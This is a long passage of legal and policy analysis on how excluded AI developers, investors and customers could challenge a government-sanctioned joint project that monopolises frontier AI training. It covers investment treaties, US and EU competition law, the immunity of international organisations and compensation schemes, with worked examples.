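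The same fund would have better prospects if the laboratory were British and the fund could rely on the 1975 treaty. If Britain also seized the laboratory's weights, as in the earlier example, the company would be worth between $8 billion and $20 billion. The fund's stake would fall to between $400 million and $1 billion, a loss of 80% to 92%. The fund would then have a strong expropriation claim for $4 billion to $4.6 billion, minus any compensation Britain had already paid the company.

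### What the joint project's treaty could change

The founding members could agree that their investors may not bring treaty claims over the ban. The CPTPP has a clause of this kind, written after Philip Morris sued Australia and Uruguay, that lets a government block arbitration over tobacco controls. A clause covering "measures to carry out the joint project" would be simple to write. Shareholders might demand a compensation scheme in return.

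Members could also end old treaties among themselves. France's treaties with Latvia and Estonia ended on August 28, 2021, according to UNCTAD. The agreement among EU countries that ended them also cancelled the clauses that protect existing investments after termination. A country that withdraws from a treaty on its own, as Italy did, usually remains bound by those clauses for years. Members would need to act before investors file claims, because a government cannot withdraw its consent to an ICSID case that has already begun.

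None of this would bind investors from countries outside the project. Under international law, a treaty cannot take away a country's rights without its consent. If Britain joined and Singapore did not, Singaporean investors could still use the 1975 treaty, whatever Britain had promised the other members.

In one case, four investors from EU countries and one from Switzerland brought a claim against Poland. The Swedish Supreme Court ruled that EU law made the resulting award invalid for the EU investors, but it left the award in force for the Swiss one.

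To close this gap, a joint project could invite the home countries of major AI investors, such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, to join, or negotiate separate agreements with them. The UN Security Council could go further and order the ban itself, which would override investment treaties because obligations under the UN Charter take precedence. But any of the council's five permanent members could veto the order, so China and Russia would have to accept a monopoly that might exclude their own developers.

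## Competition law challenges to a monopoly approved by governments

Investment treaties help only some foreign shareholders, but domestic rivals and customers can also sue under competition law, which Americans call antitrust law. In the United States, a plaintiff who wins damages receives three times the loss. Competition law exists to stop companies from forming monopolies, but it mostly does not apply to a monopoly that Congress has created. The companies that help to run such a monopoly are easier to sue, especially over anything they agreed among themselves before Congress passed the law creating it.

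The main American statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and section 2 bans companies from gaining or keeping a monopoly by anticompetitive means.

### Suing a government or the project in the United States

An excluded firm could hardly use the Sherman Act against the US government. After losing its contract to make mail sacks for the Postal Service, Flamingo Industries accused the Service of trying to create a monopoly in mail sacks. In *United States Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries (USA) Ltd* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the Service, holding that it was "not a separate antitrust person from the United States" (Government Executive, *Supreme Court*, 2004). The Court reached this result even though the Service also ran businesses outside its mail monopoly, so a federal agency in charge of the joint project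 could rely on the ruling even if it sold access to models.

But the project might not be a federal agency. The justices noted that the Postal Service aimed to break even and could not set its own prices. Forethought's project would have several governments as members and private shareholders who collect profits, so a court could more easily treat it as a business. The project would then probably claim organisational immunity. Congress could also decide in advance whether antitrust law applies to the project. In 2006 it made the Postal Service subject to antitrust law for products outside its monopoly. An excluded firm could lobby for a similar clause covering the project's commercial sales.

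Foreign member governments would be harder to sue successfully. A machinists' union sued OPEC and its member countries for fixing oil prices, but in 1981 the Ninth Circuit refused to hear the case because a ruling could have interfered with American foreign policy. A judge could dismiss a suit against governments that agree to limit training for the same reason.

Congress could expressly exempt the project from antitrust law. If it said nothing, courts would ask whether the new statute clearly conflicted with the Sherman Act. Lawyers call such a conflict implied repeal, and courts are reluctant to find it. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), investors accused banks of colluding over share offerings. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because a federal regulator already supervised the offerings closely, and antitrust judges might punish conduct the regulator allowed. In *Verizon v. Trinko*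 (2004), the Court found no implied repeal because Congress had written into its telecoms law that antitrust law still applied. Opponents who could not defeat a training ban could still try to get a similar clause added to it.

State governments have their own immunity, which dates from a 1943 case about a Californian raisin programme. A private company can share it only if the state has clearly chosen to replace competition and actively supervises what the company does. The immunity would not protect a federal project, but it could matter if a state set up its own training consortium. North Carolina's dental board, which practising dentists controlled, told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court refused the board immunity because the state had not supervised that decision. A state consortium in which leading laboratories ruled on their rivals' applications could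 lose its immunity for the same reason.

### Agreements between laboratories

American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. They condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause could be condemned automatically, because rivals would be agreeing on when to stop developing and releasing products. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

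Laboratories could not count on safety as a legal defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient towards a monitored pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, but a company might face years of litigation before finding out. Pauses that each laboratory decides on for itself are the least likely to hold, but *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) finds that they carry little legal risk.

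On September 12, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, reports that Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google responded favourably. Six days later, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies in California, arguing that a slowdown would give customers less for their money.

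*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) quotes the claim in the complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*, that the companies' deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The complaint contains no leaked documents. The confirmation came from OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The subscribers also treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that he knew the plan was legally risky.

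That last argument could work against the subscribers, since companies that ask for permission to make an agreement may not have made it yet. Praising a rival's essay doesn't commit a company to training more slowly. The subscribers would need evidence of what the companies agreed to in those weeks of talks.

Suing over a slowdown could be harder for an excluded firm than for a subscriber, because the firm usually gains when the leading laboratories slow down. It would have a better claim if those laboratories persuaded cloud companies not to serve it.

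### What companies may ask for, and what they may not do

The subscribers accept that AI companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They had little choice, because the Noerr-Pennington rule, named after two Supreme Court cases, protects such requests. In the first case, from 1961, railways had run a publicity campaign against truckers, partly through groups that appeared independent, and helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill favouring trucks. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors from lobbying together for a law, even if they want it to ruin a rival. The second case, in 1965, extended this protection to lobbying executive officials.

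Three laboratories could therefore campaign together for a joint project that would hire them and ban everyone else. If they succeeded, their rivals could not claim damages from them for the effects of the ban. Accusing officials of conspiring with the laboratories would not help, because the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1991 in a case about a billboard company whose city had restricted new billboards.

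The rule does not cover everything a company does while seeking a law:

- **Abusing the procedure.** A company loses protection if it files baseless objections merely to burden a rival. A laboratory that opposed every outside application for a training licence, whatever its merits, could face such a claim.
- **Using a boycott as pressure.** In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. Laboratories that agreed to stop releasing models until Congress acted would be in a similar position.
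- **Manipulating private standards.** In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit packed a private association's meeting to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. Many governments routinely adopted the code, but that did not protect the steel companies.
- **Going beyond what a government ordered.** During the Second World War, Canada made a subsidiary of Union Carbide its exclusive buyer of vanadium, a metal used in steel. A supplier accused the subsidiary of using this role to shut it out. In 1962 the Supreme Court let the claim go ahead because no Canadian official had ordered the exclusion.

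The vanadium case should worry a project's contractors most. They might be held liable for refusing a customer on their own initiative, although they could safely refuse one if instructed to.

### The Defense Production Act

The president can also protect cooperation between companies under section 708 of the Defense Production Act. The original version gave companies immunity for anything the government asked them to do under an approved agreement. According to White & Case (2020), officials approved 30 agreements in the law's first year, some with makers of tanks and artillery shells. In 1975 Congress replaced the immunity with a defence that companies must raise and prove if sued.

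The requirements are demanding. The U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs* requires a finding that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense", and the president or a delegate must approve the agreement. The FTC says that it and the Justice Department help develop and monitor these agreements. The term "national defense" is broad, though, and covers emergencies such as the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020).

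A president who considered uncontrolled AI a national threat could plausibly use section 708 of the Defense Production Act to let laboratories pool their training. But the section protects only the companies that take part and doesn't let them stop anyone else from training, so a monopoly would still need another law.

### Example: three laboratories and a government letter

Suppose three laboratories agree to pool their chips for one large training run and to stop all their own frontier training. The attorney general writes to them, welcoming the plan and saying that the Justice Department does not intend to sue. They have no agreement under section 708. Six months later, Congress creates the joint project, bans frontier training outside it and tells it to hire the three laboratories.

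Pooling the chips carries less legal risk than the rest of the plan. A separate federal law tells courts to weigh the benefits of joint research ventures, and limits damages to the actual loss if the companies notify the government. But that law generally does not cover a promise to stop other research outside the venture, and subscribers could challenge such a promise as a limit on output.

The letter would give the laboratories little protection, because it would only set out what the department planned to do, and subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had bought up surplus petrol to support prices, and argued that federal officials had known about the purchases and approved them. The Supreme Court held that officials' approval gave no immunity unless Congress had authorised them to grant it.

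If 50 million subscribers proved that each had overpaid by $2 a month for six months, their loss would be $600 million. The court would triple it to $1.8 billion and could make one laboratory pay the whole sum. The subscribers would struggle to prove the $2 overcharge, because they would have to show how much better the chatbots would have been without the agreement.

| Claim | Under the letter | After the statute |
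|---|---|---|
| Subscribers object that the laboratories stopped their own training | Can proceed | Fails for the period when the statute required it |
| A rival says the three laboratories got cloud companies to refuse it | Can proceed | Can proceed for lawful smaller models, unless the government ordered the refusal |
| A rival says the training ban ruined its business | No ban yet | Fails, because Congress caused the loss |
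| Customers say the laboratories agreed on prices for older models | Can proceed | Can proceed, unless the statute authorised the price agreement |

Felstead explains that the statute changes so much because a company that obeys a binding legal duty is not conspiring with its competitors. The statute would not automatically excuse conduct in the six months before it passed, and plaintiffs generally have four years to sue. Congress could cancel those claims too. In 2004 it passed a law declaring that the system for assigning young doctors to hospitals was lawful, which ended a lawsuit that young doctors had brought over it.

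The nearest real equivalent of the letter is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026). Such a document cannot suspend the Sherman Act. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was proposing legislation to control the pace of AI. Legislation would be much safer for his company than a private agreement.

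### When an international body counts as a business in Europe

European Union competition law applies to "undertakings", meaning bodies that engage in economic activity, whatever their legal form. Two cases about Eurocontrol, the international organisation that coordinates European air traffic, help show whether a joint project would count as an undertaking.

Eurocontrol collects charges from airlines on behalf of its member countries. An airline called SAT refused to pay and accused Eurocontrol of abusing a dominant position. In *SAT Fluggesellschaft mbH v Eurocontrol* (1994), the European Court of Justice held that competition law did not apply, because controlling airspace was typically the work of a public authority and collecting the charges was part of that work.

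SELEX, an Italian maker of air traffic equipment, later complained about how Eurocontrol bought prototypes and managed the intellectual property in them, and lost in 2009. IPPT's *Acquisition of prototypes and management of intellectual property* (2009) explains that this work was not an economic activity because Eurocontrol was not offering goods or services on a market.

A joint project that inspected data centres, trained models for safety research and shared the results freely could rely on both rulings. It probably could not rely on them for selling access to a model, because private companies already sell that service. The project might argue that its sales were inseparable from its safety work, but that would be hard to sustain because it could inspect and test models without selling any. Competition law would most likely apply to the sales but not to the inspections.

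### EU rules on agreements, dominance and subsidies

EU law bans agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts some that improve products or promote technical progress. To qualify, the companies must share the benefits with consumers, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave some competition in place. Three laboratories might meet these conditions for a joint research project, but not for an agreement that left no other frontier developer.

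A national law requiring the monopoly would only partly protect the companies in it. In a 2003 case about Italian match makers, the Court of Justice held that competition authorities must disregard a national law that requires companies to break EU competition rules. The authorities cannot fine companies for what the law forced them to do in the past, but can fine them if they continue after the decision to disregard the law becomes final. If a government merely encouraged the conduct, the authorities can fine companies for past conduct too.

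EU law allows a dominant position but prohibits abusing it. Excluded firms could complain if the project charged unfair prices or refused to supply them while favouring its contractor. A Greek case from 2008 is especially relevant. Greece had let a motoring club that organised motorcycle races decide, without limits or review, whether others could hold them. The Court of Justice held that this breached EU law because the club could use its power against competitors. Forethought's draft treaty would similarly let the project decide whether outsiders could exceed the training threshold. A separate licensing body with published criteria would reduce this problem.

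EU state aid rules would apply to public money that gave selected companies an advantage. A government can pay a contractor the market price, and an open tender helps to show that it did. To pay more, it must usually notify the European Commission and wait for approval. A rival can ask a national court to stop payments made without that approval, so a state aid challenge could be an excluded firm's best way to delay a project that European governments help fund.

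Governments might answer that the project provides a "service of general economic interest", such as post or electricity. EU law relaxes the competition rules if they would prevent a company from performing a public service that a government has assigned to it. In 1993 the Court of Justice accepted that Belgium could reserve profitable mail routes for its post office so that they paid for unprofitable ones, but not separate services that the basic network did not need. A joint project could use this argument if it had to give hospitals and schools affordable access to its AI, but it would have to show that it needed its monopoly to do so.

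EU countries could also invoke national security, but the treaty exception for arms production does not allow them to distort competition in civilian products. EU legislators would also find it hard to exempt the project. Congress can change the Sherman Act with an ordinary law, but the EU's main competition rules are in its treaties, which can be amended only if all 27 members agree. These rules would not bind the United States, but they could affect what its project sold in Europe.

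### Do the leading laboratories want to shut out rivals?

Excluded firms may gain more by using competition as a political argument than by suing over it. They can accuse the leading laboratories of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to serve the companies the rules are supposed to control. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing an approval process too expensive for generic drug makers.

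The charge has support on the left and right and among regulators. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said in September 2026 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). Huamani quotes Republican senator Josh Hawley as saying "there is no world" in which he would grant such an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published by the left-leaning Washington Monthly, calls the request a ruse.

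Competition lawyers are also wary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of unnamed experts. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

Amodei replied to the investor Gavin Baker that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leaders and help challengers. He pointed to SB 53's exemption for smaller companies and said the tests Anthropic favours are stricter for frontier models than for weaker ones. He also said his preferred slowdown would restrain only the best models while others caught up. In his view, AI concentrates power even without regulation because the companies with the most computing power have such an advantage, but he thinks fair public institutions can limit that concentration.

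This is a good answer for the rules he describes, because a small company gains if only its larger rivals have to slow down. The answer is weaker once the small company catches up and has to meet the same requirements with less money and experience. It would not work at all for a joint project that permanently banned outsiders from the frontier, because the small company could never catch up. A laboratory that supported such a ban while hoping for the contract would find the charge very hard to rebut.

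Some of these critics may not side with the excluded firms, however. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) distrusts Amodei as a regulator of his own industry but agrees with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. Someone with that view might welcome a public monopoly that Anthropic did not run.

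## Suing an international organisation that has immunity

Eurocontrol won its competition cases because judges examined its work and decided it was not running a business. But an organisation with immunity can usually end a lawsuit before a judge considers what it did. National courts might therefore refuse to hear an excluded firm's complaint against a joint project with immunity, even if the complaint was strong. The firm would then have to sue someone else or use a procedure the project had agreed to.

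### Where immunity comes from

Governments grant international organisations immunity so that no single member can use its own courts to control them. Seven members are building ITER, a fusion energy project, in France. ITER's *Independence* says that immunity protects the project from "pressure or control" by any government.

An organisation's founding treaty usually establishes its immunity in general terms. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) grants ITER the immunities it needs for its work in each member's territory. An organisation then signs a more detailed agreement with its host country. CERN, whose site crosses the French-Swiss border, has one with each country.

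National law makes the immunity binding on judges. The main American statute is the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945. Under its text in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, an organisation qualifies only if the United States takes part in it through a treaty or an Act of Congress and the president designates it by executive order. Designated bodies include Intelsat, the satellite organisation that Forethought recommends as a model. *Executive Order 13451* (Bush, 2007) added ITER a year after its members signed the founding treaty. *Designating the Board of Peace as a Public International Organization* (Trump, 2026) added a new body in January.

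The president can also limit an organisation's immunity or revoke its designation for almost any reason, without a vote in Congress. An excluded firm with allies in the White House could therefore ask for either. This would help the firm less if the founding treaty separately gave the project immunity that American courts had to respect.

### What CERN and ITER grant

The table compares CERN's *Protocol on the privileges and immunities* (2004) with ITER's founding treaty and ITER's *Agreement on the privileges and immunities*, which every ITER member except the United States signed.

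| | CERN | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| Who can waive immunity | Its council | Its council, unanimously |
| Arbitration clauses in contracts with outsiders | Compulsory in written contracts | Optional |
| Damage claims by people without a contract | CERN must provide a fair and binding way to settle them | ITER must compensate people if it is legally liable, but keeps its immunity |
| Seizing property to collect an arbitration award | Not among the listed exceptions | Allowed |

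CERN's rules give a claimant a better chance of a hearing, while ITER's make it easier to collect any money awarded. A joint project's treaty could combine the two.

The CERN and ITER rules do not suit an excluded firm very well, because neither organisation forbids others to do physics. CERN must settle claims in "disputes of a private nature", such as an unpaid bill or a damaged building. Under the same duty, the project could argue that refusing a training licence is a public decision and so is not covered.

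ITER must also obey French law on safety, licensing and the environment, despite its immunity. A joint project under the same rule would need local permits for its data centres. Opponents could challenge those permits by suing the authority that issued them, which might delay construction even if they could not sue the project.

### American courts after Jam

In 2015 farmers, fishermen and a village in Gujarat, India, sued the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private-sector lending arm, in Washington. The IFC had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power station that the plaintiffs said was polluting their land and water. An internal audit had criticised the IFC's supervision of the borrower. Lower courts dismissed the case because the 1945 Act gives organisations the "same immunity" as foreign governments, and they read this as the immunity governments had in 1945,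 which was almost total.

In *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision 7–1. It held that the Act gives international organisations the same immunity foreign governments have today, which Congress narrowed in 1976 by allowing lawsuits over commercial activity. When the case returned to the D.C. District Court (2020), that court explained that this exception covers commercial activity in the United States and acts performed there in connection with commercial activity elsewhere. It can also cover acts abroad that have a direct effect in the United States.

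The villagers still lost. Judges look for the core of a complaint, which they call its "gravamen", and the D.C. Circuit (2021) found that the core of this one was the harm done in India, even though the IFC had made its lending decisions in Washington. After the first dismissal, EJIL: Talk!'s *Jam v IFC before the D.C. District Court* had predicted that hardly any lawsuits would follow the Supreme Court's ruling.

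An American developer would have less trouble meeting the geographic requirement, since it would suffer its losses at home, but it would also have to show that the project had acted commercially, which would be harder. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the Supreme Court asked whether a government had done the kind of thing private companies do. A government that buys boots for its army is acting commercially, but one that restricts currency exchange is not. A joint project would therefore act commercially when it bought chips or sold access to models, but probably not when it refused a competitor permission to train.

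The Inter-American Development Bank imposed severe sanctions on firms after investigating corruption and fraud in contracts it financed. The firms sued, arguing that the bank had acted commercially and had waived its immunity, but the D.C. Circuit (2022) rejected both arguments.

The project's founders could remove the commercial exception in its charter. The Supreme Court said in *Jam* that the 1945 Act sets only default rules, and that an organisation's charter "can always specify a different level of immunity". Excluded firms would therefore have good reason to lobby senators over the immunity clause before the Senate voted on the treaty.

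### The European test

In Europe, courts must weigh an organisation's immunity against the claimant's human right to a court hearing. Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy, two British programmers, had worked for the European Space Agency in Germany since 1977 through outside companies. When their contracts ended in 1990, they claimed that German law had made them the agency's employees. The agency pleaded immunity and refused to waive it. The programmers had also asked the British government to intervene, but it did not reply.

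In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously upheld the European Space Agency's immunity. The Court said that governments cannot escape their human rights duties by handing work to an international organisation. An important question is whether claimants have "reasonable alternative means to protect effectively their rights". Waite and Kennedy could have gone to the agency's independent appeals board, or sought damages from the companies that had hired them out.

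Claimants can lose even when they have no other way to seek redress. In 1995 the Bosnian Serb army killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica, a United Nations "safe area" where Dutch peacekeepers were stationed. Relatives sued the UN and the Netherlands. In *Stichting Mothers of Srebrenica and Others v. the Netherlands* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights agreed that the relatives had no other way to pursue the UN but still upheld its immunity. The court stressed that military operations under the Security Council were fundamental to the UN's purpose, and noted that the relatives' claim against the Netherlands was still pending.

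A joint project created by an ordinary treaty would resemble the space agency more than the UN, especially if it sold access to its models. The Srebrenica ruling would help the project more if the Security Council had ordered the training ban.

National courts can also apply the test more strictly. In 2009 Belgium's highest court upheld a decision to lift the immunity of the Western European Union, a defence organisation, because its staff appeals body was not independent enough. An excluded European firm could challenge the project's appeals procedure on the same ground. An American firm could not rely on this test in US courts, because the United States is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

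### Why the Tin Council's creditors lost

The International Tin Council, an organisation of 23 countries and the European Economic Community, tried to keep tin prices stable by buying and selling the metal in London. According to the legal database i-law, the council's buffer stock manager announced on October 24, 1985 that he could no longer meet his commitments. The London Metal Exchange stopped trading tin the same day. The council owed many millions of pounds to banks and metal brokers, who then sued its members.

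In the Court of Appeal's *Maclaine Watson and Co Ltd v. Department of Trade and Industry* (1988), the creditors lost because the member countries were not liable for the organisation's debts. If the members had been liable, they could not have claimed immunity, because the court treated the contracts as commercial.

In *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd. v. Australia* (1989), the House of Lords gave two main reasons for rejecting the creditors' claims against the council's members. First, British law had given the council the legal capacities of a company, so the council alone was a party to its contracts. Second, Lord Templeman found no plausible evidence that international law made the members responsible for the council's debts, as the creditors had argued. In any case, British courts could not enforce such a rule unless Parliament had made it part of British law. He warned that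 a ruling for the creditors would leave Britain to pay the whole bill and then try to recover shares from the other members.

Lord Griffiths agreed with the result but thought the creditors had suffered "a grave injustice". In 1944 a minister had assured Parliament that it was inconceivable that an international organisation would break a contract and leave a British supplier without redress. Lord Griffiths said governments would have to solve the problem through diplomacy. In 1990 the members agreed to pay £182.5 million, much less than the creditors had claimed.

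The ITER treaty expressly frees members from liability for the organisation's debts and actions. Companies selling chips to a joint project whose treaty had the same clause would be wise to ask member governments for guarantees before delivery. An excluded firm would usually have no contract with the project, so it could not bargain for a guarantee.

### Suing a member government

The project's immunity would not stop a firm from suing the government that enforced the ban. The Srebrenica relatives eventually had partial success by suing the Netherlands, which the Dutch Supreme Court held liable in 2019 for 10% of the damages owed to relatives of about 350 of the victims.

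An American firm could bring the constitutional claims available against any federal ban. It could also argue that Congress may not let an international body make American law. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the D.C. Circuit refused to treat decisions by the parties to an ozone treaty as binding law in American courts, partly because doing so would raise serious constitutional questions. The government could answer that Congress itself wrote the training ban and only let the project grant exemptions.

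A victory would affect only one country's law. The court could not order the project to approve a training run, and other members' bans would continue. Suing a foreign member in American courts would be harder because the country might claim its own immunity, as the international lawyer Rosalyn Higgins noted in a report on members' liability. Some foreign investors could avoid the immunity problem by bringing a treaty claim.

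### Contractors, arbitration and enforcement

A private laboratory that trained models for the project would not become immune just by signing a contract. An excluded firm could sue it for stealing trade secrets, for example. But the laboratory could argue that it only followed instructions, and it would not be responsible for the training ban. The 1945 Act also protects an organisation's property "by whomsoever held", so the firm might be unable to seize the project's chips from the laboratory's data centre. Rules like CERN's would also protect project documents, even those held by the laboratory.

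Under *Waite and Kennedy*, European judges may count a firm's ability to recover its losses from the contractor as a reasonable alternative to suing the project, and so uphold the project's immunity.

Arbitration is a better option for firms that have a contract with the project. The 1945 Act lets an organisation waive its immunity in a contract, and a clear waiver would avoid an argument over whether agreeing to arbitration was enough to waive it. The two sides might still dispute immunity after an award. In *Groupement d'Entreprises Fougerolle v. CERN* (1992), construction companies asked a Swiss court to annul an award, and the court had to consider whether CERN was immune from that request.

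A firm can also raise its objections when someone tries to enforce a decision against it. If the project sued a developer for breaking a licence, CERN-style rules would let the developer bring a directly related counterclaim. A government that prosecuted an illegal training run would have to defend its law in court. Breaking the ban just to get a hearing would be reckless, though, because the developer could lose its equipment or its executives could go to prison.

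### A refused developer chooses where to sue

In this invented example, a Californian developer applies to the joint project for an exemption like the one in Forethought's draft treaty. Inspectors confirm that the developer's model could not meaningfully automate AI research, but the project refuses without giving reasons. The developer suspects that the laboratory working for the project has used secrets from its application. The project also owes the developer $40 million in chip rental fees, under a contract with an arbitration clause.

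The developer expects a quick approval to be worth $1 billion. Its lawyers estimate the chances of winning each claim:

| Claim | Value if successful | Chance | Expected value before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the project for refusing the exemption | $1 billion | 2% | $20 million |
| Against the US government over the training ban | $1 billion | 15% | $150 million |
| Against the laboratory for using its secrets | $100 million | 30% | $30 million |
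| Arbitration over the unpaid rent | $40 million | 80% | $32 million |

If each lawsuit costs $20 million and the arbitration costs $3 million, suing the project directly is not worthwhile. The developer should start the arbitration and sue the government at once, asking for interim relief. If the lawsuit against the government takes two years and permission is by then worth only $200 million, the lawsuit's expected value falls to $30 million. That still exceeds its cost, but the arbitration becomes the better investment. The developer should also look for more evidence before suing the laboratory, because project documents may be unavailable.

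### Immunity or an independent tribunal?

There are good reasons to keep these disputes out of national courts. Judges in nine founding countries could give the project conflicting orders, and one country's court could stop a training run that the other eight had helped to fund. Lawsuits could also expose security measures or technical secrets. But complete immunity would let the project reject competitors' applications for bad reasons without ever explaining why.

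An independent claims tribunal could hear complaints without giving any one country's courts control. The United States and Iran created one in The Hague in 1981, after the hostage crisis, with three American, three Iranian and three other judges. The US government suspended many Americans' lawsuits against Iran and sent their claims to the tribunal. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), partly because the tribunal gave claimants another way to seek payment. Awards to American claimants came to more than $2.5 billion, and Iranian money set aside in advance helped to pay them, whereas the Tin Council's creditors had no such fund.

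A tribunal for the joint project would need judges whom the project could not appoint or dismiss, short deadlines, and closed hearings when a case involves dangerous information. Firms might still file weak claims to cause delay or learn secrets, and judges might get technical risks wrong. The treaty could reduce these dangers by keeping the ban in force during a case and leaving inspectors to assess a model's risks. The tribunal could cancel refusals that were biased or unexplained, and award compensation for broken contracts or seized property.

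Governments that want the project to have strong immunity should also support a tribunal to hear claims against it, because under *Waite and Kennedy* European courts would then be less likely to hear those claims themselves.

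## Paying excluded firms and investors to accept the project

Governments could keep many disputes from reaching a tribunal by paying firms and investors to give up their claims before the ban took effect. The payments would only have to leave recipients better off than fighting would, so they could be smaller than the recipients' full losses.

### The least a firm would accept

A firm that fights has a chance, p, of blocking its exclusion. If it succeeds, it keeps a frontier business worth V. If it fails, it receives an award, L, which may be zero. Fighting costs c either way. A firm that cares only about money should settle if the offer is at least:

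pV + (1 − p)L − c

All these amounts are on top of what the firm could still earn under the ban.

If V is $10 billion, p is 0.2, L is $1 billion and c is $0.1 billion, the chance of winning is worth $2 billion and the chance of an award is worth $0.8 billion. Subtracting the cost of fighting leaves $2.7 billion, about a quarter of what the firm could lose, and this is the minimum it should accept. The table shows how the minimum changes with the firm's prospects.

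| Situation | p | L | Minimum offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.2 | $1 billion | $2.7 billion |
| The firm has more allies in Congress | 0.3 | $1 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Courts are expected to award nothing | 0.2 | $0 | $1.9 billion |
| Congress has already passed a clear ban | 0.05 | $0 | $0.4 billion |

Governments could settle with excluded firms most cheaply after passing the ban. But they most need to reduce opposition before the vote, when firms have their best chance of stopping the project. They could write the compensation offer into the bill and pay less to firms that sign after a deadline.

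There is also a maximum the government would pay. If it expected to lose $50 billion of benefits if a firm blocked the project, and its own legal costs were $0.1 billion, it could pay the firm up to $10.9 billion and still be better off than if it fought. Any sum between $2.7 billion and $10.9 billion would suit both sides. Neither side knows p, so a firm might hire lawyers and buy advertisements partly to raise the payment it can demand.

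### What governments could offer

Different excluded groups want different things, and some of these would cost a government much less than cash.

| Payment | Who would want it most | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Venture funds and foreign shareholders | Expensive and unpopular |
| Shares in the project | Large laboratories and long-term investors | Shareholders may oppose safety delays that reduce profits |
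| Guaranteed access to models | Start-ups that build products on them | The project could later raise prices or withdraw features |
| Supply contracts | Chip sellers, cloud companies and laboratories with data centres | Governments may overpay, and suppliers come to depend on one customer |
| Permission to keep other business | Laboratories that did not win the project's contract | Permitted work could hide frontier training |

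Venture funds usually have to return money to their own investors within about ten years, so they would prefer cash or shares they could sell. A start-up that never planned to train a frontier model might accept guaranteed access alone.

A government gives up little by letting excluded firms train smaller models or sell existing ones. This permission compensates them only if the ban would otherwise have stopped that work.

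### COMSAT and the telephone companies

In July 1962 AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, launched Telstar, a communications satellite funded with its own money. Weeks later, Congress assigned the American share of a planned global satellite system to a new private company, COMSAT, which later represented the United States in Intelsat.

The U.S. *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* reserved half of COMSAT's shares for approved carriers, the established telephone and telegraph companies. It let them elect six of the 15 directors, though no carrier could vote for more than three candidates. The Act also promised carriers access to the satellites on fair and equal terms.

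The carriers had to buy their shares. Time reported that they paid $20 a share for 5 million shares, of which AT&T received 2,895,750. This gave AT&T 29% of the company for $58 million, and it had bid for 50% more. Time also reported that when the public shares went on sale, their price jumped to $27 within four minutes. At that price, AT&T had gained about $20 million, so the government had given the carriers something valuable without spending any money.

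The shares did not end the carriers' resistance. Joseph Charyk, COMSAT's former president, recalled in an interview for COMSAT History that AT&T and the other carriers insisted COMSAT had no monopoly on satellite services within the United States. They could argue this because the Act allowed additional satellite systems if the national interest required them.

Some carriers also lost interest in owning COMSAT. Their combined stake had fallen from 50% to about 38% by the end of 1968, and International Telephone & Telegraph sold 716,250 shares that year (COMSAT, 1969). In 1972 the FCC, the US communications regulator, opened domestic satellite services to all qualified applicants. It also told AT&T to plan to give up its COMSAT stake if the company wanted to offer competitive satellite services (COMSAT, 1973).

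A joint project that paid firms in shares would need a separate promise from each firm not to challenge the ban. It should also require firms to keep that promise even after they sell their shares.

### British bonds and American tobacco quotas

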